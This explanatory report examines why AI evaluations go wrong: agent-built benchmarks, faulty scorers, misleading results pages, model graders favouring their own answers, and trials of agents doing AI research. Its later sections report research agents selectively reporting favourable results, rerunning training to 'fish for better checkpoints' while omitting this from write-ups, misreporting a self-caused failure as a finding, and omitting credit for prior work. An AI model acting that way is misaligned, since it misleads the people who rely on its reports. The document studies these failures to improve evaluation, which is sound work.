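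The short benchmark ranked 13 models in much the same order as the original ten benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.94. To see which agreed better with human judgement, the researchers had people rate the models' plans for jobs in homes, hospitals and other places. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.85 for the short benchmark and 0.83 for the originals. On a second measure, which counts pairs of models in the right order, the short benchmark got about three more of the 78 pairs right. Even this small advantage may come partly from the test's design, because people rated the plans on eight equally weighted criteria that mirrored the agents' eight skills. The short benchmark had a much clearer advantage in speed, running 3.4 to 4.6 times as fast as the originals.

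### Designing a new benchmark

In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write benchmarks of about 50 new tasks that would rank models in the same order as an expensive benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each of the five had up to 16 hours per benchmark. It could see the scores and logs of seven models and try its tasks on them, while three other models stayed hidden until the final check.

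The ten benchmarks that the agents built ranked models poorly. On average they put 53% of pairs of models in the right order, with a range of 41% to 69%. A random ordering of ten models would get 50% right on average and would typically fall about 12 points above or below that, so even the best of the ten results could be luck. Six of the benchmarks also shrank the differences between models to less than half their original size.

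Zhu and colleagues collected new answers from every model for the final check, so an agent couldn't gain by saving only the answers that suited it. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its scoring rules and ordered 75% of the pairs among the seven visible models correctly. With new answers, the benchmark it submitted ordered 55% of those pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's benchmark ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly, but only 14% of the pairs that included a hidden model. Both builders were also among the seven visible models, so each was writing a test of itself and other models. The main results don't show whether either benchmark favoured the model that built it.

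Kalelioğlu (2026), in *Agentic IT*, reports a test in which AIMultiple, an industry research company, had 16 models each design two benchmarks, one on turning questions into database queries and one on calling tools. Each model had to write at least 24 test cases, a program to run them and a scorer, then test four other models twice on every case. The prompt also required each model to decide which quality standards a benchmark needs and to show that it had met them.

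AIMultiple's ranking of the 16 models is not reliable. Each model made one attempt per topic, and the intervals around the scores average 33 points wide. The judges were also contestants, and the two main judges disagreed on 195 of 672 criteria. But one finding was unanimous and doesn't depend on close calls. None of the 32 submissions showed that its scorer gives blank answers about zero or that it gives correct answers full marks.

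The scorers may have worked, but the agents never showed that they did. The agents may not have thought of the checks. In one pilot where the prompt named the checks, the agent ran them for both topics. A user who wants these checks should therefore ask for them.

### Blank answers and correct answers

The two checks matter because a broken scorer can produce a believable score. Let t be the model's true pass rate, f the scorer's false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers that it marks as right), and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured score is then

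t(1 − r) + (1 − t)f

A scorer that passes everything (f = 1, r = 0) gives correct answers full marks, so only the blank answers reveal the fault. If a scorer rejects everything (f = 0, r = 1), only the correct answers reveal it. Smaller faults narrow the measured gap between models. If f and r are both 10%, true pass rates of 60% and 66% become measured scores of 58% and 62.8%.

An agent that does nothing can score well on published benchmarks. τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, supplied the airline tasks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. τ-bench checks whether the company's database is in the right state at the end and, on some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains certain text. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes. *Establishing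 Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. Newer benchmarks can avoid this problem. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that sends one uninformative reply and stops passes none of 397 validation tasks.

The other check requires running correct answers through the whole process, written as a model would write them. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" would have accepted "96.124991…" copied from its own key, so a test using the key's answers would have missed the error.

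Both checks should also use the complete harness, because a sound scorer can still give wrong results when other software calls it. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault in his own use of τ-bench. The scorer records the agent's final database, resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the two results, but it never restores the agent's version. Chen's harness scored each session again after it had ended, and this second scoring compared the reference solution with itself. When he corrected this for 4,320 sessions, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent came first. Checking with correct answers would not have revealed the fault, but checking with a do-nothing agent probably would have, because that agent would have passed.

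Even a scorer that passes both checks may accept answers that are plausible but wrong. Chen planted 63 faults in three evaluation systems, and his tests caught 56 of them. None caught a scorer that was too lenient about numbers close to the right answer. A few near misses with known grades, such as 95 when the right answer is 96.12, would test for that directly.

### Errors on the results page

A results page can be misleading even when the scorer works correctly. Suppose a model passes 60 of the same 100 tasks at both low and high reasoning. At low reasoning it fails the other 40, while at high reasoning it fails 25 and times out on 15. If the page drops the unfinished runs, high reasoning appears to score 60 out of 85, or 70.6%. The apparent gain of 10.6 points comes entirely from dropping the timeouts. An agent can make this mistake unintentionally, because pandas, a widely used Python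 library for data tables, skips missing values by default when it calculates an average. If the chart's scale also starts at 55%, the bar for high reasoning will be about three times as tall as the bar for low.

If the time limit is part of the test, the score is 60%. If the test is meant to measure what the model could do with more time, the score is a range from 60% (it would fail all 15) to 75% (it would pass them all). Chen describes work by Gao and Zhou (2026) that reports such ranges when the stored records leave some results unknown.

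A margin of error would also have made a reader more cautious. The false gain of 10.6 points has a 95% interval from about −3 to +24, calculated from the two scores alone. Agents often omit such information. In AIMultiple's test, every agent ran its cases twice, but only 10 of the 32 submissions reported how much scores varied between runs.

The agent may also choose what to report after seeing the results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so the underlying models could not have seen it in training. Both systems used test results to decide which experiments to report, and favoured those with high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes used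 only part of the data, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the paper. They occasionally replaced the measure that the user had requested, but the researchers found no evidence that they did so to improve the result. (Deliberate manipulation of scores is a separate problem.)

Having many measures makes selective reporting easier. The planning-first version in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote an average of 12 measures per agent. If two settings are equally good and a page compares them on 12 independent measures, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Measures taken from the same runs overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Naming the main measure before the run avoids the problem.

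Written summaries are another source of error, because they tend to include explanations of the figures. A summary of the faulty chart might include the claim that more reasoning helped the model check its work, which the run did not measure. In AIMultiple's test, 22 of the 32 reports failed the check for unsupported claims, though the judges often disagreed, so that figure is only a rough guide. In interviews for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), one practitioner described a mock-up in which the AI had typed in a wrong figure instead of calculating it. Another worried that policymakers would act on summaries containing claims that the data does not support.

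### How often models get analysis and charts wrong

Error rates for data analysis have fallen quickly. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (2026) gives results for 71 models on the same 43 questions. GPT-4o, from November 2024, answered 20 correctly, and GPT-5 answered 35. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had answered all 43 correctly. OpenAI's models went from answering none of the five questions that contain statistical traps to answering all of them. Plotly sells analysis software, and its exam is so small that a model with a 5% error rate on such questions would have an 11% chance of a perfect score. Even so, error rates measured on models from 2024 or 2025 are clearly out of date.

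*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) tested seven models on building dashboards, which are pages of linked charts and controls, from a dataset and a description of what the user wanted to learn. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a page that loaded properly 85.8% of the time. In 73.3% of cases, the page also completed a demonstration that the model had written for it.

Wang and Deng examined 30 dashboards that loaded and ran without errors, and found defects in 21. In seven of those, the main problem was in the calculations or in connecting the data to the charts. One dashboard treated a comparison group as zero after the user had filtered it out, and so displayed a false value. This is the reverse of the mistake with the timeouts, where missing results were left out of the average when they should have counted as zero.

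The models did not seem to hide these faults. Each model chose which features to demonstrate, but the controls it left out were about as likely to work as the ones it included. The models wrote each page in a single conversation and could not test or repair it, so a coding agent would probably do better.

In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners used ChatGPT to make 178 charts, of which 22 were unusable and another 20 had serious flaws. ChatGPT misinterpreted 33 of the charts. In *DV-World* (2026), about half of the errors that agents made in spreadsheet charts were wrong data values. This doesn't show how often a chart is wrong, but it does suggest that readers should check the numbers before the design.

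### What an auditable page needs

A reader can catch most of these errors if the page links to the right records.

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw run logs, with every answer and grade | Whether the grades are right and why tasks failed |
| Task identifiers | Whether both settings had the same tasks, and how the agent chose them |
| Versions of the model, benchmark, harness and scorer | Whether a repeat run would test the same thing |
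| Settings, including time limits and retries | Whether the comparison was fair |
| Every excluded or unfinished run, with the reason | Whether the exclusions changed the result |
| Scores for blank and correct answers | Whether the scorer works at both extremes |
| Code that recalculates each figure from the logs | Whether the charts and the text match the data |

Existing tools supply parts of this. One-Eval saves the dataset names, the portions it used, its column choices and a log for each task. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a tool that marks each of nine fields in an imported run as observed, inferred or unavailable. If a scorer needs a field that the tool did not observe, the report lists that field and gives no score. Chen's published records come with code that recalculates nearly all his statistics without calling a model again. The code also checks each source file against a digital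 fingerprint to detect changes.

Recalculating the figures shows only that they match the records. AIMultiple reran all 32 scorers on the saved answers and reproduced every results table, including those in the 22 reports that failed the check for unsupported claims. Recalculation does not prove that the saved answers are genuine, so Zhu and colleagues collected new ones. A user can do the same on a small scale by rerunning a random sample of the tasks.

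Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a language model detect methodological flaws in the work of the two research systems. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

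## Experiments on models grading their own outputs

A reader can use the run logs and code to check every figure on a results page, but the figures still depend on the accuracy of the grades. When a model grades free text, the reader also needs to know how often it passes a wrong answer, and whether it does so more often when it wrote the answer itself.

### What counts as self-preference

A model may give its own answers higher marks than another model's because they are better, because it prefers a familiar style, or because it repeats the mistake that produced the answer. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney", and if it grades that answer without an answer key, it will probably mark it correct. It would do the same for another model's "Sydney", so this isn't favouritism, but it inflates the model's score just as much.

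Many early experiments couldn't distinguish a model that prefers its own answers out of bias from one that prefers them because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker one can correctly prefer its own answer every time and still score as a narcissist on a test that only counts preferences.

One way to rule out better answers is to look only at wrong ones. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, do this with a ratio:

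self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

The ratio divides a grader's false-pass rate on its own answers by its false-pass rate on answers from unrelated models, leaving out other models from the grader's family. A grader that passes 30% of its own wrong answers and 20% of unrelated models' wrong answers has a ratio of 1.5. One that passes 40% of any model's wrong answers, including its own, is a worse grader but has a ratio of 1, which means it shows no self-preference. The ratio is therefore most useful for comparing models, while a user testing a single model needs the false-pass rate itself.

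The ratio doesn't distinguish a preference for familiar style from a repeated mistake, since either can make a grader pass its own wrong answers. The older research is mostly about style and recognition, and its findings on particular models are now out of date. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues helped establish language models as graders, and warned that the order in which answers appear can change the verdict. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own text, and found that self-preference rose with recognition. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues found that graders gave higher marks than people did to text with low perplexity, which is text that is predictable to the model. They suggested that a model favours its own writing because that writing is familiar.

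### Eight recent models ranking medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large measurement. Eight models each answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical question service. Every model then graded all eight answers to each question, which were unnamed and in random order. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from best to worst.

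To avoid rewarding or punishing a model for the quality of its answers, the researchers compared different graders' ranks for the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other graders rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the rank bias is +2. The table also compares scores in the same way and shows how often each model ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

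| Model | Average rank from all eight graders | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own answer ranked above a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
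| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures in the table imply that Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other seven models gave them an average rank of about 4.7.

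The last column shows why counting wins is misleading. Opus 5 almost always put itself first, but the other models usually put it first too. The two Qwen models rarely put themselves ahead of anyone, yet they still ranked their weak answers higher than the other graders did. However, rank bias can't fully measure bias in a model whose answers already rank near the top. The other graders placed Opus 5's answers at about 2.0, and no answer can rank higher than first, so its rank bias could hardly have exceeded +1. Its score of +0.97 is nearly the maximum, and is weak evidence of how biased Opus 5 would be if its answers were mediocre.

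Self-grading can also bias scores and ranks in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, and the gap was larger for its competitors' answers. If Terra graded its own answers for a results page, the score would probably be too low by the other graders' standards, while a ranking based on Terra's grades would place it too high.

A larger limitation is that the standard comes from other models. If Sol recommends an unusual treatment and later ranks that answer first, it may be favouring its own style, repeating a medical error, or recognising a good answer that the other seven models missed. Doctors could help determine which, but Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their blinded physician review.

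They also tested longer exchanges, in which each of the eight models held 200 consultations with a patient played by a model from another developer, Mistral. The average rank bias was about half as large, between +0.53 and +0.62, and did not clearly change as the conversations got longer.

### Hidden names and detailed criteria

Hiding the models' names, an obvious precaution, did not prevent the bias in the main medical experiment. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with every answer labelled by model, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so knowing the names can't be the main cause.

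Labels can also affect scores in other tests. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no right answer in which models made selections instead of writing text. When the graders didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias against their own selections remained after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and grader severity. The researchers then labelled selections as the grader's own or as another's, without naming any model. Graders raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

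The two results are consistent if much of the bias comes from how the answers are written. A medical answer has a style even without its author's name, while a bare selection has almost none. The labels may also differ in strength. "Yours" directly identifies the model as the author, but "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the model identifies with that name. Removing every sign of authorship is still worthwhile because it is easy and prevents the effect that Chae and colleagues found, but it will probably not make a model neutral about its own prose.

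For 100 medical questions, the researchers removed the five detailed grading criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The average rank bias was 1.26, almost the same as with the criteria.

The form of the question matters more. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a model chose between two answers than when it graded one answer at a time, whether by a single score or a series of yes-or-no criteria. A results page normally needs only grades for one model's answers, so it can avoid head-to-head comparisons.

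Self-preference also depends on the content of the criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria written by people, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. Criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy, also led to more self-preference than criteria that describe a merit. In a separate test of whether answers followed instructions, dropping criteria on which graders often disagreed reduced the bias, but those may be the criteria that need judgement most.

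### Grading when the right verdict is known

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference is an error or just a difference of opinion, using two benchmarks where a program can determine the correct verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench supplies programming problems with hidden tests, and the researchers used 177 problems and 5,685 tests. Twelve models produced answers and then graded all twelve sets. On LiveCodeBench, a grader judged whether a program would pass a particular test. The table shows the results for some of the models, with separate ratios for the grader's own code and for code by other models in its family.

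| Grader | Correct verdicts on LiveCodeBench | Ratio for its own code | Ratio for its family's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The most accurate grader had by far the highest ratio. An accurate grader can have a high ratio, because a ratio of 20 could mean that GPT-5 passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models', or 2% and 0.1%. A very accurate grader's ratio has a small denominator, so small changes in the denominator change the ratio a lot.

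GPT-5's failures might also be harder to spot, since a strong programmer's bugs are often subtler than a weak one's. To test this, the researchers sorted the programs by how often the twelve graders had judged them correctly and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest, where it had few failures to judge. Difficulty seems to explain some of the ratio of 20, but far from all of it.

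On IFEval the effect was much weaker. Eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. It is harder to justify an undeserved pass on a simple check, such as looking for commas, than on a prediction of what a program will do.

When a program can determine whether an answer is correct, as on both benchmarks, it should do the grading. Giving a model a reference answer to grade with helps less reliably. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that grade image captions and found that adding reference captions changed how much the models favored their own captions in most cases. Every model tested showed some bias toward its own captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption a perfect score of 1.000 despite errors, while most other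 graders gave it lower scores than they usually give.

To find the cause, Pombal and colleagues then asked nine open-weight models whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for code that graders recognised as their own and 0.72 for their own code that they failed to recognise. This agrees with Panickssery's finding that recognition and preference are correlated. Familiarity explained less of the preference than recognition did. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each grader, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48, so models favoured their own code even over equally predictable code by others.

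Neither test rules out repeated mistakes. A model may recognise code that uses its usual approach, and if that approach is wrong, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the code. An experiment could separate the effect of style from that of repeated mistakes by having another model rewrite each wrong answer in its own style without changing the error. If the first model still passed the rewritten answer, style would be an unlikely reason.

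More reasoning by the grader doesn't seem to remove self-preference. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right verdict 84% of the time at its default setting and 92% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its self-preference ratio was 0.98 at the default and about 1.6 at the other three. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high. The intervals are wide, so the apparent rise in Sonnet's ratio may be chance. The ratio could also rise even as grading improved overall, if extra reasoning removed more false passes for other models' answers than for Sonnet's own.

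Results on HealthBench give an idea of how much this changes a score. The benchmark has no certain answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from different developers as the standard. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself four to five points too many out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B almost eleven. The two Llama models had ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, meaning they graded themselves more strictly than they graded unrelated models.

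Some of the milder cases of bias disappeared when the researchers compared each model only with others of similar quality. Qwen 3 235B's ratio on HealthBench fell from 1.12, which had suggested bias, to 0.95, while GPT-5's fell only from 1.54 to 1.38.

### Relatives, outsiders and panels

A developer might use a sibling of the tested model as the grader because it is cheap and already available. The LiveCodeBench results are evidence against doing so. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B were the only OpenAI models in the study, so each one's family ratio measures how it graded the other's code. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B was higher for GPT-5's code than for its own. Ansari and colleagues also found that models from one family ranked the family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than models from other families did, but that average includes each model's grades for its own answers, so it doesn't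 isolate the effect of belonging to the same family. Together with the earlier evidence that graders favour models trained on their outputs, these results give developers good reason not to treat a sibling as an independent grader.

A grader from another company avoids that problem, but it also has to grade well. As with Song's reviewers, skill can matter more than independence. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B scored GPT-5 more than twelve points too low relative to how it scored other models. Using Gemma as the grader instead of GPT-5 would have replaced a moderate bias in GPT-5's favour with a much larger one against it.

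Panels use several graders and take the majority verdict, in the hope that their biases cancel out. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model in each of five families. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 alone wrongly passed its own failed tests 20.2 times as often as it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The panel wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests at 4.2 times that same baseline rate. Not all of the remaining excess is favouritism, because the baseline is GPT-5's own low error rate and most of the other panel members make more mistakes than GPT-5. On IFEval, the panel did not clearly reduce the ratio for any of its members.

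The main obstacle is that graders make some of the same mistakes. If five graders each pass 20% of wrong answers, and their errors are independent, a majority will pass a given wrong answer only about 6% of the time. Now suppose a quarter of the wrong answers are convincing, and each grader passes 60% of those and one in fifteen of the rest, which still comes to 20% overall. The majority will pass about 17% of wrong answers, so five graders will be only slightly better than one.

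Pombal and colleagues measured how much real graders share errors by looking at criteria that every model's output had failed. The right verdict on all of these is "fail", so any agreement beyond chance about which ones to pass must come from shared errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when all verdicts match, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. In the example with convincing answers, alpha is 0.33. The IFEval figure comes from only 60 criteria, but the difference fits the finding that the panel helped more on LiveCodeBench, where its members shared fewer errors.

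The model being tested shouldn't be on the panel either. When the researchers removed each grader's family from the vote used as the standard on HealthBench, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 1.00, which indicates no self-preference, to 1.26.

### The arithmetic of a lenient grader

Even a grader with no self-preference can produce a false improvement in scores if its false-pass rate changes between two runs. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 tasks right at low reasoning and then grade its own answers. If it passes 95% of the right answers (57) and 20% of the wrong ones (8), its measured score is 65%.

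Suppose that at high reasoning the model still gets 60 tasks right, but the longer reasoning makes its wrong answers more convincing, so the grader passes 40% of them. The grader now passes 57 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The measured score rises eight points to 73%, although the model hasn't improved.

No experiment seems to have measured how much a self-grader's false-pass rate changes with the reasoning setting, but there is reason for concern. In the medical tests, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for question, grader, author and order of presentation. Longer answers may contain more useful information, but Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers got high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference grew with output length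 on HealthBench and LiveCodeBench.

If the error rates are known, the true score is easy to recover:

true score = (measured score − false-pass rate) / (pass rate on right answers − false-pass rate)

At low reasoning this gives (65 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 60%. At high reasoning it gives (73 − 40)/(95 − 40), which is also 60%.

The correction requires a person to measure the error rates at each setting by checking a sample of answers. If a tester measured the false-pass rate only at low reasoning and used 20% for both runs, the corrected score at high reasoning would be 53/75, or 71%. The false gain would grow from eight points to eleven.

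The sample should include both answers the grader passed and answers it failed, and the person should not see the grader's verdict before deciding. The sample also has to be fairly large. With 50 wrong answers checked by hand, an estimated false-pass rate of 40% has a standard error of about seven points, which adds an error of about five points to the corrected score.

When 60% of the answers are right, a person has to grade about 125 to find 50 wrong ones. Those 125 human grades would estimate the true score directly, with a standard error of 4.4 points, so the correction may not be worth making for a single run. It saves work when the tester can apply the same error rates to many later answers from the same model, at the same setting, on the same kind of task.

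### Human grades and Epoch AI's own work

Human checks are most valuable where there is no answer key and models' judgments may differ from those of experts. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Model graders agreed only weakly with the scientists. Telling a model to act as a scientist, or letting it look up literature, helped little. Training on the scientists' ratings worked better, and a fairly small model trained this way beat the leading models by up to 27%.

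People show a similar bias. The scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, and a user who checks a model's answers by hand may likewise favor the ones that match the user's opinions. Having several people grade the same answers independently can at least show how much the grades depend on the grader.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how well models did five kinds of work normally done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded the models' output by hand against the criteria it uses for employees, where 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to a model.

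Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier criteria. For example, models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments. Epoch would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for revision. It had already removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

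In one failure directly relevant to self-evaluation, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for a pilot experiment on other models so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked only whether the report matched the data would have passed it, because the runs really had failed. To find the error, someone had to ask why the runs returned no answer.

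Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

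The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is stronger evidence of misjudgement than the medical rankings, because people who need the work done had decided which version was better. It is less clear that the models were favouring themselves in particular, since they may prefer machine-written work in general, as Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues found with graders of clinical answers. Testing this would require including other models' output. Epoch's staff may also value features of their house style that an outsider would not. But the reason hardly matters to a manager deciding whether to accept a model's work, because the model would have submitted the worse version if it had been given the choice.

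Models may also learn to write for graders like themselves. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is an impression from use, not a measurement. If he is right, replacing a self-grader with another company's model would not solve the problem, because the answers would appeal to both graders.

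### When a model's own grades are useful

The best argument for self-grading is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but it is easy to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a model may need many attempts to repair a program but only one run of the tests to see that the repair worked.

Running code or tests seems to be important when models check work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which hundreds of research agents reviewed one another's studies, and concludes that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Models can sometimes find their own mistakes too. Maier reports that about a third of the agents in the first laboratory (20 of 62) openly put right something they had claimed before they published their studies. An agent that runs a test gets information it didn't have when it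 wrote the answer, whereas one that only rereads its answer may well misunderstand the question again if it did so the first time.

Model graders also save time and money. Ansari and colleagues collected 13,760 judgements, most of them comparisons of eight medical answers or consultations. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. RAND, an American research institute, describes the cost and slowness of expert grading as a constraint on testing models at scale. A developer who tests a new version every day often has no realistic way to get grades except from a model.

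Consistency is a weaker argument because, although a model can apply one set of instructions to thousands of answers, its verdicts may depend heavily on those instructions. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. In the medical experiment, graders were fairly dependable about which answers were strong but much less so about close calls. With and without the five criteria, they chose the same best answer 87% of the time but ranked all eight answers in the same order only 16% of the time.

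A self-grader is better at finding large differences than small ones. If a new version of a model stops answering half the questions, almost any grader will detect the change. A comparison of two reasoning settings may depend on five or ten borderline answers out of a hundred, which a person can read in an afternoon.

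## Trials of agents doing AI research

An agent that does research has to judge its own work after every experiment. It must decide whether a gain is real, whether to keep going or try something else, and whether the result is good enough to report. Developers mostly describe successes on work that people had planned, so their accounts provide little evidence of how well models make these decisions. In 2026, several outside groups gave agents whole research projects and checked the results themselves.

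### Rediscovering a training method

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can find a training technique as good as one people discovered recently. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the early results, which came out in October.

The technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Developers often train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass a test. A failed test shows that the program is wrong but doesn't identify the mistake, so SDPO also uses the error message. It gives the same model its failed attempt and the message, and the model computes how likely it would now be to write each word of that attempt. Training then moves the model's original probabilities toward these new ones.

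Suppose the model writes a program that divides by the length of a list and crashes when the list is empty. Without the error message, the model might assign a 70% probability to dividing without checking the length first. After reading "division by zero", it might assign 10%. Training makes that line less likely and leaves the probabilities of most other lines about the same. The method needs no stronger model as a teacher, and the model can learn from the old attempt without writing new ones.

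Owen and Bye's main test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one chip) and no internet access. It had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one, proposing ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results itself. Owen and Bye then expressed the new technique's improvement over the existing one as a share of SDPO's improvement. If the existing technique scored 50% and SDPO scored 60%, a new technique that scored 51.5% would achieve 15% of SDPO's gain.

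Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

The comparison is hard for the agents because SDPO is a known success, while other human teams trying to improve training at the same time may have found nothing. Giving several skilled researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours would show how often they match SDPO, and they might do so only rarely.

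But a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the low scores. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Even when given the paper's text, Fable 5 did not match the published result.

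### What the agents claimed

Owen and Bye's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Their main evidence is that Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score higher.

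Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some of the measures. Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on. Astra later also failed to credit earlier work. It never named the SDPO method in its account, even though it had searched for "SDPO" in the code it had been given.

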